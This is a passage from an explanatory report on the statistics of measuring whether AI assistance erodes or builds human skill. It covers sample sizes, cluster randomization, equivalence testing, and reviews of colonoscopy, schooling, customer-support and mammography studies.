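| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 7.5 points |

Ten times as much auditing improves the result by 0.6 points. Even if the bank knew each officer's accuracy perfectly, the figure would be 7.4, because officers are assigned to the AI at random and one group may get more of the better ones. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same calculation for psychology experiments, where extra trials per person help most when each person's results vary widely from trial to trial. Here, 100 decisions already reduce that variation to less than half the spread between officers.

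To detect a 4-point effect, the bank needs more officers:

```
Officers per group = 2.8² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 5.95 / (0.04² × 100) ≈ 122
```

That makes about 245 officers in total, with 100 audited decisions each. Detecting a 2-point effect would take four times as many officers, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Readers of published studies often can't make this calculation. Only six of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how many clinicians took part, and the numbers ranged from 7 to 358. Pooling studies doesn't solve the problem. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* combines studies in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. None of those studies reported the correlations needed to account for this overlap, and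 the pooled confidence intervals are probably too narrow, according to the review.

### How alike one officer's decisions are

The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| ICC | Minimum detectable effect with 60 officers | Officers needed to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.7 points | 82 |
| 0.03 | 6.6 points | 164 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 points | 245 |
| 0.10 | 10.9 points | 449 |

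The earlier examples were more optimistic. They assumed a standard deviation of 6 points between officers' scores, which gave a standard error of 1.5 points. With 100 decisions per officer, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a total of 6 implies only small differences in skill, equivalent to an ICC of about 0.007. With an ICC of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 11 points and the standard error nearly doubles.

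The Norwegian colonoscopy study offers a rough check. Before the 13 doctors had the AI, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres ranged from 12% to 46% across doctors. The counts Pedersen and colleagues published for each doctor give an ICC of about 0.03. Some of that reflects differences between the doctors' patients, which a bank could avoid by giving all its officers the same test files. On this evidence, an ICC of 0.007 looks too low and 0.05 somewhat cautious.

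Most published ICCs describe sites rather than individuals. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. The correlation is probably stronger within one person's work than within a site. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention* found that ICCs for measures of how doctors delivered care were on average 3.9 times as high in medical practices where the data came from a single doctor as in those where the data came from several.

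The number of decision-makers needed also depends on the outcome being measured. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a quarter of the ICCs in primary care datasets exceed 0.02, but for measures of how staff deliver maternity care, a quarter exceed 0.33. A study of how often officers overrule the AI, or how long they spend on a file, may therefore need more officers than a study of accuracy. The bank can estimate its ICC from old files before the trial, but such estimates are often very uncertain, so it should plan for a range of values.

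### The price of randomizing branches

Randomizing whole branches keeps officers with the AI apart from those without it, but colleagues in a branch also resemble each other. They share a manager, a local economy and habits. Suppose two decisions by different officers in the same branch have a correlation of 0.02, and two by the same officer still have a correlation of 0.05, which includes the 0.02. Each audited decision then shares its officer with 99 others and its branch with 400 more by four colleagues:

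```
Design effect = 1 + 99 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.02 = 13.95
```

This raises the minimum detectable effect from 8.1 points to 12.4. The true figure is higher because the bank has only 12 branches from which to estimate how much branches vary. For trials with fewer than about 40 clusters (here, branches), Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend replacing the 1.96 and 0.84 with larger values from the t-distribution, which depend on the number of branches minus two. With 12 branches, this correction raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.1 and the minimum detectable effect to 13.7 points. An AI would have to prevent nearly half of all mistakes for this trial to detect its effect reliably.

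A trial that randomized branches would need about 115 of them, with 575 officers, to detect a 4-point effect. Randomizing individual officers would take 245, or about 320 if one in eight comparison officers gets the AI anyway. Randomizing branches needs fewer officers only if more than about a third of the comparison officers would otherwise get the AI. Hemming and Taljaard advise randomizing at the lowest practical level for this reason. To measure the total effect of equipping a branch with the AI, the bank would have to find more branches, perhaps by joining with other banks.

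### Using a baseline test

A test before the trial can reduce the number of officers, because it shows which ones were already good. If the AI group happens to contain more of them, the analysis can correct for it. Suppose the baseline test explains half of the true variation between officers. The variance of an officer's score then has these parts, in squared percentage points:

```
Without a baseline:   105 between officers + 20 from luck = 125
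With a baseline:       52 between officers + 20 from luck =  72

Officers needed:      245 × 72 / 125 ≈ 142
```

(The last line uses unrounded figures.) For the bank's own 60 officers, the minimum detectable effect falls from 8.1 points to 6.2. The bank still couldn't detect a 4-point effect alone, but two or three banks of its size could together.

The test explains half of the variation only if it is long enough and officers' skill is fairly stable. With 100 baseline files, the correlation between officers' true accuracy at the start and end of the year has to be about 0.77 for the test to explain that much. With the same correlation but only 20 files, luck would affect the scores so much that the test would explain less than a third of the variation, and the trial would need about 180 officers.

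The bank should adjust for the baseline score rather than subtract it from the final score. Subtracting would add all the luck in the first test to the result, so the trial would need about 173 officers instead of 142. If the correlation between the two scores were below 0.5, subtracting would be worse than having no baseline.

### Detecting a change in the effect

Many questions about long-run use concern differences between effects. The bank may want to know whether the AI helps new officers more than experienced ones, or whether its benefit fades. These differences are usually harder to detect than the benefit itself.

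Suppose half of the 60 officers are new. The AI's effect on each group, new and experienced, is then estimated from 30 people instead of 60, so its standard error is 4.1 points rather than 2.9. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of 5.8 points, twice the original, because it includes the error in both estimates. The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 16 points.

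*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why detecting a difference between effects, called an interaction, takes so many people. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the number quadruples again, to 16 times the original. For example, if the AI adds 5 points for new officers and 3 for experienced ones, the average effect is 4 and the difference is 2. The bank would need 245 officers to detect the average and about 3,900 to detect the difference. The increase is smaller in an example from the blog Data Colada, where a second experiment tests whether some condition removes 70% of an effect. If the first experiment had 100 people in two groups, the second needs 800 in four.

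Measuring the habituation and skilling effects also requires many officers. If the bank divides its officers equally among the four histories, each comparison uses only half of them, so detecting an effect of 4 points takes about 490 officers. The double wedge spreads officers over more histories, so it suits large trials.

A change over time is easier to detect if the bank follows the same officers, since someone who is always above average raises both the January and December results. With the correlation of 0.77 and 100 audited decisions at each end of the year, a study of 60 officers could detect a change of 6.8 points or more in the AI's effect. A fall from 10 points to 4 would be slightly too small to detect.

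Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by mistakenly comparing the significance of two results instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose the AI's effect is 7 points in January, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.7, and 5 points in December, with an interval from −0.7 to 10.7. The estimates differ by only 2 points, which could easily be chance, but a manager might conclude that the benefit has disappeared because only the January result is significant. Data Colada lists this error among the likely reasons so many studies of interactions appear to succeed.

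### Significant results from small studies

A small study can still get a significant result by luck, but it will probably overstate the effect. With 60 officers and a standard error of 2.9 points, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 5.7 points. If the true effect is 4, every significant estimate in the right direction is too high. This is what happens on average at different true effects:

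| True effect | Power | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 6.8 points |
| 2 points | 11% | 7.0 points |
| 4 points | 28% | 7.4 points |
| 8 points | 79% | 9.0 points |

A significant result would look much the same whether the AI added 1 point or 4. If the true effect is 1 point, about one significant result in six has the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by Gelman and Carlin with slightly lower power, in which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% have the wrong sign.

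This exaggeration, often called the winner's curse, comes from paying attention only to significant results. The average of all the estimates, significant or not, would be correct. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the exaggeration grows as power falls. A stricter significance threshold lowers power, so it can make the exaggeration worse. Laboratory studies of AI have this problem too. With 52 developers, Shen and Tamkin's experiment could produce a significant result only if the estimated effect was at least about 0.55 standard deviations, so its estimate of 0.74 may well be too high.

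Exaggerated results also lead to later studies that are too small. If the bank planned a second trial around an estimate of 7.4 points, it would calculate that it needed only about 72 officers. If the true effect were 4 points, that trial would have a one-in-three chance of a significant result. The likely nonsignificant result would look like evidence against the AI, even though the problem was that the first estimate was too high.

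*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that half had less than 13% power to detect the treatment's true effect. Researchers usually plan trials to detect a worthwhile effect, but many treatments turn out to have a smaller one, so the paper doesn't attribute the low power to careless planning. At 13% power, a significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

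They suggest shrinking estimates towards zero by an amount learned from all these trials. Using their figures, a 6-point estimate from the loan trial would shrink to about 3.8 points. This assumes the loan trial is like a typical medical trial, which is debatable, but using the 6 points unadjusted is probably worse.

### Testing for no important loss

Low power also makes it easy to miss a loss of skill. If a year with the AI lowers officers' unassisted accuracy by 4 points, a withdrawal test with 60 officers and no baseline will give a non-significant result 72% of the time. The bank could then accurately report that it "found no deskilling" even though its officers had lost skill.

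Pedersen and colleagues reported no deskilling because the change from before the AI to after it was not significant. Converted roughly into percentage points, their 95% intervals run from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7 for less experienced doctors, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 2 for experienced ones. They were looking for a 5-point gain while doctors used the AI, so a 5-point loss would presumably matter too. The Norwegian results do not rule out a real loss, and a study in Poland did report a significant fall among experienced doctors.

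The Norwegian study was also smaller than its plan required. The plan specified 688 examinations per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,370 even if all examinations are independent, so a group of the planned size had about an even chance of detecting the rise. Pedersen and colleagues later raised the total from 4,128 to about 5,000, but the seven less experienced doctors contributed only 476 examinations after the AI was gone, and three of them did 25 or fewer. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that this phase may have been too small.

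An equivalence test asks for positive evidence that a difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the groups pass if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Here are four invented results for the skilling effect, with a margin of 2 points either way:

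| Officers | Estimate | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1 | −5.7 to +3.7 | Unclear |
| 60 | −7 | −11.7 to −2.3 | A loss of more than 2 points |
| 400 | −1 | −2.8 to +0.8 | Unclear |
| 2,000 | −1 | −1.8 to −0.2 | No important difference |

In the last row, the loss is statistically significant but too small to matter. With 60 officers, the bank could not pass this test even if its estimate were exactly zero, because its interval is 9.5 points wide and the margins are only 4 points apart.

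If the bank cares only about losses, it can test in one direction. It would then need about 770 officers, by a formula in Rutterford and colleagues, for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 2 points if the true loss is zero. The baseline test described above would cut this to about 450. With a margin of 4 points, the bank would need about 190 officers without a baseline, but it could then dismiss a loss of 3 points as unimportant, even though a loss of 4 was the reason for concern.

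The estimates behind published claims of "no effect" often fail equivalence tests. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald re-analysed 135 such claims from leading economics journals. For the average claim, 36% to 63% of the supporting estimates failed even lenient tests.

Choosing the margin means judging how large a difference matters, which *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes can be difficult. A margin that is too narrow leaves the test with little power, and one that is too wide makes passing it meaningless. The bank could start from what a mistake costs and how often its officers have to rely on their own judgment. It should set the margin before the withdrawal test, because anyone who has already seen an interval from −2.8 to +0.8 can find reasons to choose a margin of 3 points, which that result would pass.

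## Field studies without random assignment

Few organisations can randomly assign an AI to hundreds of people for a year, but hospitals, schools and companies already keep records on many more people than that, often over several years. Researchers have used these records to look for long-run effects. However, chance didn't determine who used the AI or when, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

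### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that detects polyps in late 2021. It compared only examinations done without the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

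The doctors were still using the AI in the second period. Their centres had joined a randomized trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the 648 examinations come from days when it was off. Every doctor used the AI, so the trial can't show how they would have performed if they had never used it.

The published 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points. The four counts are enough to reproduce it:

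```
Standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 2.29 points

95% interval   = −6.05 ± 1.96 × 2.29 = −10.5 to −1.6 points
```

This treats the 1,443 examinations as independent. Lasting differences between doctors do little harm here, because the same doctors worked in both periods. But the AI may have affected some doctors more than others, in which case a different 19 would have given a different average. If the doctors did equal numbers of examinations, this adds the variance of their true changes, divided by 19, to the squared standard error:

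| Standard deviation of doctors' true changes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 points | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| 5 points | −11.1 to −1.0 |
| 10 points | −12.4 to +0.3 |

The counts for the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy study by Pedersen and colleagues suggest a figure of about 5 points, though six doctors allow only a rough estimate. With that figure, the fall in Poland would still be significant. That result would be less secure if whole centres had changed, for instance because of new schedules. With only four centres, a standard deviation of 5 points between them would widen the interval to between −12.7 and +0.6.

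Budzyń and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for patients' age and sex and allowed each doctor different baseline odds of finding an adenoma. The odds after the AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). This model assumes that the AI changed every doctor's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't allow for the variation in the table.

### What else changed that winter

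The patients in the second period differed somewhat in sex and age. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. In the regression, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of adenoma detection of younger patients, equivalent to detection rates of roughly 37% and 14%. For age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 26 percentage points, which is very unlikely given the small change in the median.

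A change in the reasons for examination is harder to rule out, because the records lack a reason for 35% of patients before the AI arrived and 40% after. In Norway, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of patients with symptoms. Still, only a large hidden shift would matter much. If surveillance patients had dropped from 30% to 15% of those with no recorded reason, the overall detection rate would have fallen by only about 1.5 points.

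Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain after adjustment. She also points out that the article doesn't make clear whether all the later patients were assigned at random to examinations without the AI. If staff knew the schedule and booked patients with suspected polyps on AI days, the other days would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors would have seemed to get worse. Comparing the ages and referral reasons of patients on the two kinds of day would be a simple check.

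Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds season and general time trends to the list of rival explanations. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter, so the AI's introduction coincided with any seasonal change in patients or staffing. Data from the same months a year earlier would help separate the AI's effect from seasonal effects.

The doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with the AI. The real rise was probably larger, because Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations after each centre introduced the AI. Busier doctors could inspect the bowel more quickly, and Zhou notes that the article doesn't report inspection times. Osmani also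 doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

Letters to the journal mostly discuss how AI might cause such a change. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. Consistent with this idea, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But these rates represent only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to show that doctors were still finding the growths that matter most.

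In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials with proper control conditions. They also repeat the warning that existing trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit, because this kind of spillover could have made the comparison examinations worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points across 20 trials. If AI had lowered unassisted detection by 6 points in all those trials, the gain over doctors who never had it would be only about 2 points. Zhou finds the warning hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

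### A flat result in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unassisted detection in their before-and-after study of 13 Norwegian doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time are as much of a problem as in the Polish study. The outcome measure also differed, because the Norwegian doctors counted polyps of any type that they estimated to be at least 5 millimetres. Missing only tiny adenomas would therefore lower a Polish doctor's score but not a Norwegian doctor's.

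The less experienced doctors' average polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after it, mostly because doctors with lower rates did a smaller share of the examinations. The three who did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase had all started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before, this shift alone would have raised the group's average to 35.8%.

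Polyps should also have been easier to find in their later patients. The median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a group in which doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26% to 15%. In the study's data, each extra five years of age raises the odds of finding a polyp by about a fifth, which at this detection rate adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of finding one. The published comparison of the first and last phases accounts for which doctor did each examination but not for these differences between patients. A steady detection rate could therefore hide some loss of skill.

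The six experienced doctors are a better match for the Polish doctors. They did 1,045 examinations in the last phase, and their mix of patients changed less. The six doctors' detection rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%.

### Whether the results conflict

A true loss of 3 or 4 points would be consistent with both studies, even though the Polish one reported significant deskilling and the Norwegian one reported none. The Polish interval runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points, and the interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from about −5 to +2. Subtracting the Norwegian change from the Polish one gives a difference of about −4.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −10.5 to +1.3. Comparing the published odds ratios instead gives a slightly clearer difference, but it still isn't statistically significant.

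Both studies could also be right even if the true effects differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days in the same month, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. A doctor who relies on AI to direct her attention on Monday may still wait for its signals when she works unaided on Tuesday, but probably not after several months without it. Such a habit would be temporary, like the frustration that a delayed withdrawal test is meant to exclude, but it would still harm the patients she sees without AI in the meantime.

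A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues had a more optimistic result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a commentary on it, describes three years of data from one centre, with over 4,700 colonoscopies matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved over time, including when they worked without the AI. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. But the better doctors could have improved over three years anyway, and the centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop the system.

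A dispute about the study's cancer figures casts doubt on the matching. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura's team, answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, so the AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study didn't measure. That explanation is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the rest of the study. If matching left one group with more than twice the cancer rate of the other, it may also have left differences that affect how many adenomas doctors find.

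*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. It reported that the AI-trained doctors did better in their later independent work. This is closer to the comparison needed to measure the skilling effect, but with only six doctors in the study, one or two unusually good ones could have produced the difference.

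### Adding people who never had the AI

The Polish study would be much more convincing if it had included similar centres that didn't introduce AI that winter. Suppose their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months. Season, staffing and other shared influences would then account for about 3 points of the 6-point fall, and the AI for the other 3.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in decision quality among people who didn't get the AI from the change among people who did. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is only valid if they would have changed by the same amount without the AI, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the AI arrived, but they can't observe how the people who got it would have changed afterwards without it.

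Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, apply the method to 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one county in central China, with up to 30 months of marks. In June 2025, a survey asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. Use was rare in 2022 and stayed low throughout 2023, but about 80% had started by the time of the survey. For pupils who started in month g, the effect in a later month t is:

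```
Effect(g, t) = average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) among pupils who started in month g
             − average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) among pupils who never started
```

Y is a pupil's mark, and g − 1 is the month before the pupil started. If marks fell between February and September by 21 points among pupils who began in March 2024 and by 1 point among pupils who never started, the estimated effect in September would be −20 points. Strömberg and colleagues calculate this effect for every starting month and average the results.

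Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 19 minutes less on each assignment, down from about 64. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. That is a drop of 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The drop is so large in standard deviations partly because averaging across subjects reduces the differences between pupils. In mathematics alone, marks fell 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would move the same pupil to about the 20th percentile.

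The results for entrance exams need more care. Pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 18% lower in the college entrance exam and 24% lower in the one for senior high school, but they were a small minority. The average loss among all users was about 7% in each exam, because most had started recently and the exams cover several years of material. Each pupil takes these exams only once, so nobody can check whether the scores of users and never-users followed parallel trends before the users started. The older pupils who later used AI had done about as well as never-users in the 2022 high-school entrance exam, which partly addresses this problem.

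### When people start at different times

A common older method, two-way fixed effects, also subtracts average differences between pupils and between months. It can go wrong when people start at different times and the effect grows, because it partly uses people who already have the AI as a comparison group for those who have just got it. These invented marks show the problem:

| Pupils | June | December | Change |
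|---|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| Started in July | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Never started | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Pupils who started using AI in July lost 5 marks compared with pupils who never started, but they appear to have gained 10 compared with the January starters, because the January starters were still getting worse. Strömberg and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each group of starters only with pupils who never used AI. They estimate an average effect of −13.5% over all the months after starting, while the older method gives −10.4%.

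Researchers can instead use everyone who hasn't started yet as the comparison group, but this group shrinks as more people start. In the Chinese county, it fell from nearly every pupil in 2022 to about 20% in June 2025, when only never-users were left. A change in the group's marks could therefore come from a change in who was in it. Using only never-users keeps the group the same, but pupils who avoid a tool that four in five of their classmates use may be unusual in other ways, such as having stricter parents. If nearly everyone starts using AI, later studies may have no comparison group.

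Strömberg and colleagues report results with both comparison groups, and the estimates and standard errors agree to two decimal places for every outcome. Results from groups this different should rarely match so closely, so the software may have used the same group both times. Until someone checks this, the agreement adds little support for the findings.

### Possible problems with the Chinese evidence

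The marks of users and never-users were very close and moved together in the ten months before the users started. This is good evidence against a gradual decline that led pupils to try AI, but it can't rule out a sudden change. A pupil might lose interest in school in March, and in the same month stop studying and start copying answers from a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues respond that drops of this size were extremely rare among pupils who weren't using AI. Such drops were also rare in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils who lost interest would have done so without using AI. Sudden changes of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

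Pupils also had to remember when they first used AI, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to look up the date they had registered for each tool, but nobody knows how many did. If pupils gave dates that were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, which didn't happen. Dates that were too early would make the effect appear to build up slowly. For example, if AI lowered marks by 20% at once, but half the pupils reported the date they opened an account and only started using the tool six months later, the average loss in the third month would look like 10%. This may explain part of the gradual decline over the first six months, as Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge.

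A different and more serious kind of error would arise if a pupil remembered that his marks collapsed in spring 2024 and assumed that he started using AI then. His marks would appear steady until the reported date and then fall, just as they would if AI had caused the drop. Login records from the AI companies would show when he really started, and whether any pupils who denied using AI had used it.

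AI users might affect other pupils too, for example if teachers set easier exams when a class falls behind. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar loss of about 23% on exams that were the same across the county. The marks of pupils who never used AI were also not clearly linked to the share of their classmates who did.

The size of the effect is harder to explain than its direction. Pupils saved roughly 2 to 3 hours of homework a week out of 42 to 44 hours of study, or 5% to 6%, yet lost 20% of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues argue, plausibly, that homework teaches more per hour than most other study and that pupils who use AI for weekend homework probably use it for other schoolwork too. Pupils who reported using AI for more than five hours a week lost about 30%, and those who used it for less than an hour lost about 5%. This pattern fits a harmful effect of AI, but pupils chose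 how much to use it, so other differences between them could also explain it.

The tools also changed during the study. The loss five months after pupils started shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because pupils and teachers adapted. So even if the estimates are right for these pupils, they may overstate the loss for pupils who start now.

### Exam marks and professional judgment

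These results bear only indirectly on professional decisions. Pupils are given homework for practice, so a pupil who lets a chatbot do it loses the benefit even if every answer is right. A loan officer's job is to make good decisions, so if the AI helps her do that, the bank gains something even if she learns less. She also already has the skills the pupils were meant to learn, and she sees her mistakes cost the bank money.

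The bank's closest parallel to these pupils is a new officer who learns the job by deciding applications. If she copies the AI's recommendations, she may look competent for months without learning to assess a borrower, just as the pupils' homework scores rose while their exam marks fell. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than almost any pupil without it. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users got exam marks similar to those of non-users. But these pupils may have had closer supervision or known better how to learn with AI, so making everyone spend more time wouldn't necessarily help. A bank could look for trainees who make unusually fast decisions with unusually good results, and test them without the AI.

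### Outages in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs at a software company. The company gave some agents an AI that suggested replies during chats earlier than others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Access to the AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average, and by much more for new and less skilled agents.

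This design has two advantages over the Chinese study. Company records show when each agent got the AI, so the study doesn't depend on agents' memories, and the company largely decided the timing, rather than the individual agent. But managers may still have chosen certain teams first, perhaps because those teams were doing well or badly, so the rollout isn't equivalent to random assignment.

Occasional AI outages gave the researchers a natural test of how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had used the AI still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, after allowing for changes among agents without it. The gain was clearest among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that using the AI improved the agents' own skills. One likely reason is that the AI had learned from the company's best agents, so its suggestions showed newer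 agents what a good reply looks like.

An outage has some advantages over a planned test. Agents can't practise for it because they don't know it is coming, and they are dealing with real customers. The frustration of suddenly losing a tool should make them slower, if it has any effect, so it can't explain why they were faster. But outages may happen on unusually busy days, when the customers and the pace of work are different. Comparing the agents with colleagues who were working without the AI during the same hours would remove most of this problem.

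The outage results are limited mainly because they measure speed rather than quality. An agent can finish a chat faster because she has learned the right answer or a standard reply that ends the conversation. The overall results are somewhat reassuring, because the less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality while they had the AI. But the most experienced agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly, so the benefit for new staff may not extend to experts like the Polish doctors.

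The bank would learn little from recording its own outages. If the AI is down for 1% of the year, the 30 officers who have it will decide about 300 applications without it. Comparing these with 300 decisions made by the other officers in the same hours gives a standard error of at least 3.7 points, which is too large for the bank to detect a 4-point loss of skill. The customer-support study could use outages because its agents handled millions of chats.

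## Randomized trials in workplaces, clinics and schools

A few randomized trials have followed patients, businesses and pupils for weeks or years. These trials assigned the AI at random, so seasons and pupils' motives can't explain their results, as they might in the Polish and Chinese studies. But a trial that randomizes patients can reveal little about how AI changes their doctors, even if it precisely measures the effect on patients' care.

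### 100,000 women and 16 radiologists

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the second group, the AI rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

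With AI, screening caught 80.5% of known cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 12% fewer with AI, or about 82 cases instead of 93. The difference wasn't statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more), but the trial aimed to show that AI doesn't raise the number by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

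The rise in sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) partly reflects what is counted. The table uses the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Per 1,000 women | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| All known cancers | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. More women in the AI group are known to have cancer, probably because screening found some cancers that would otherwise have been detected after the two years, or never. If the AI had found these extra cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding a dangerous cancer early may save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. The interval cancer rate avoids this ambiguity, which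 is a good reason to make it the main outcome.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that each radiologist rolled a die before a session and read without AI on a 1 to 3 and with it on a 4 to 6. As a result, neither group of women got the better radiologists.

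This is a serious limitation for studying long-run effects on radiologists. Enrolment lasted 20 months, and the radiologists used AI in about half their sessions throughout. The 73.8% therefore measures how regular AI users perform on a day without it. If radiologists who had never used AI would have caught 76%, the AI's gain over them would be 4.5 points instead of 6.7. If the radiologists in the trial had learned from the AI's marks, the gain over those who had never used it would be larger than 6.7 points. The trial can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason that the Wisconsin bail trial couldn't.

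The trial's own records aren't enough to settle this either. The group without AI had about 360 known cancers. Comparing sensitivity in that group between the first and second halves of the trial would give a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about 13 points or more. The die rolls don't help much, because they gave all the radiologists nearly the same exposure to AI. A radiologist who rolled the die 200 times would almost certainly have used AI in 40% to 60% of sessions.

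The trial also changed two things at once, because the AI group's radiologists had AI assistance and most of that group's examinations had one reader instead of two. The number of readings was 44% lower with AI. A hospital choosing between the two systems needs this comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI on one radiologist's judgment.

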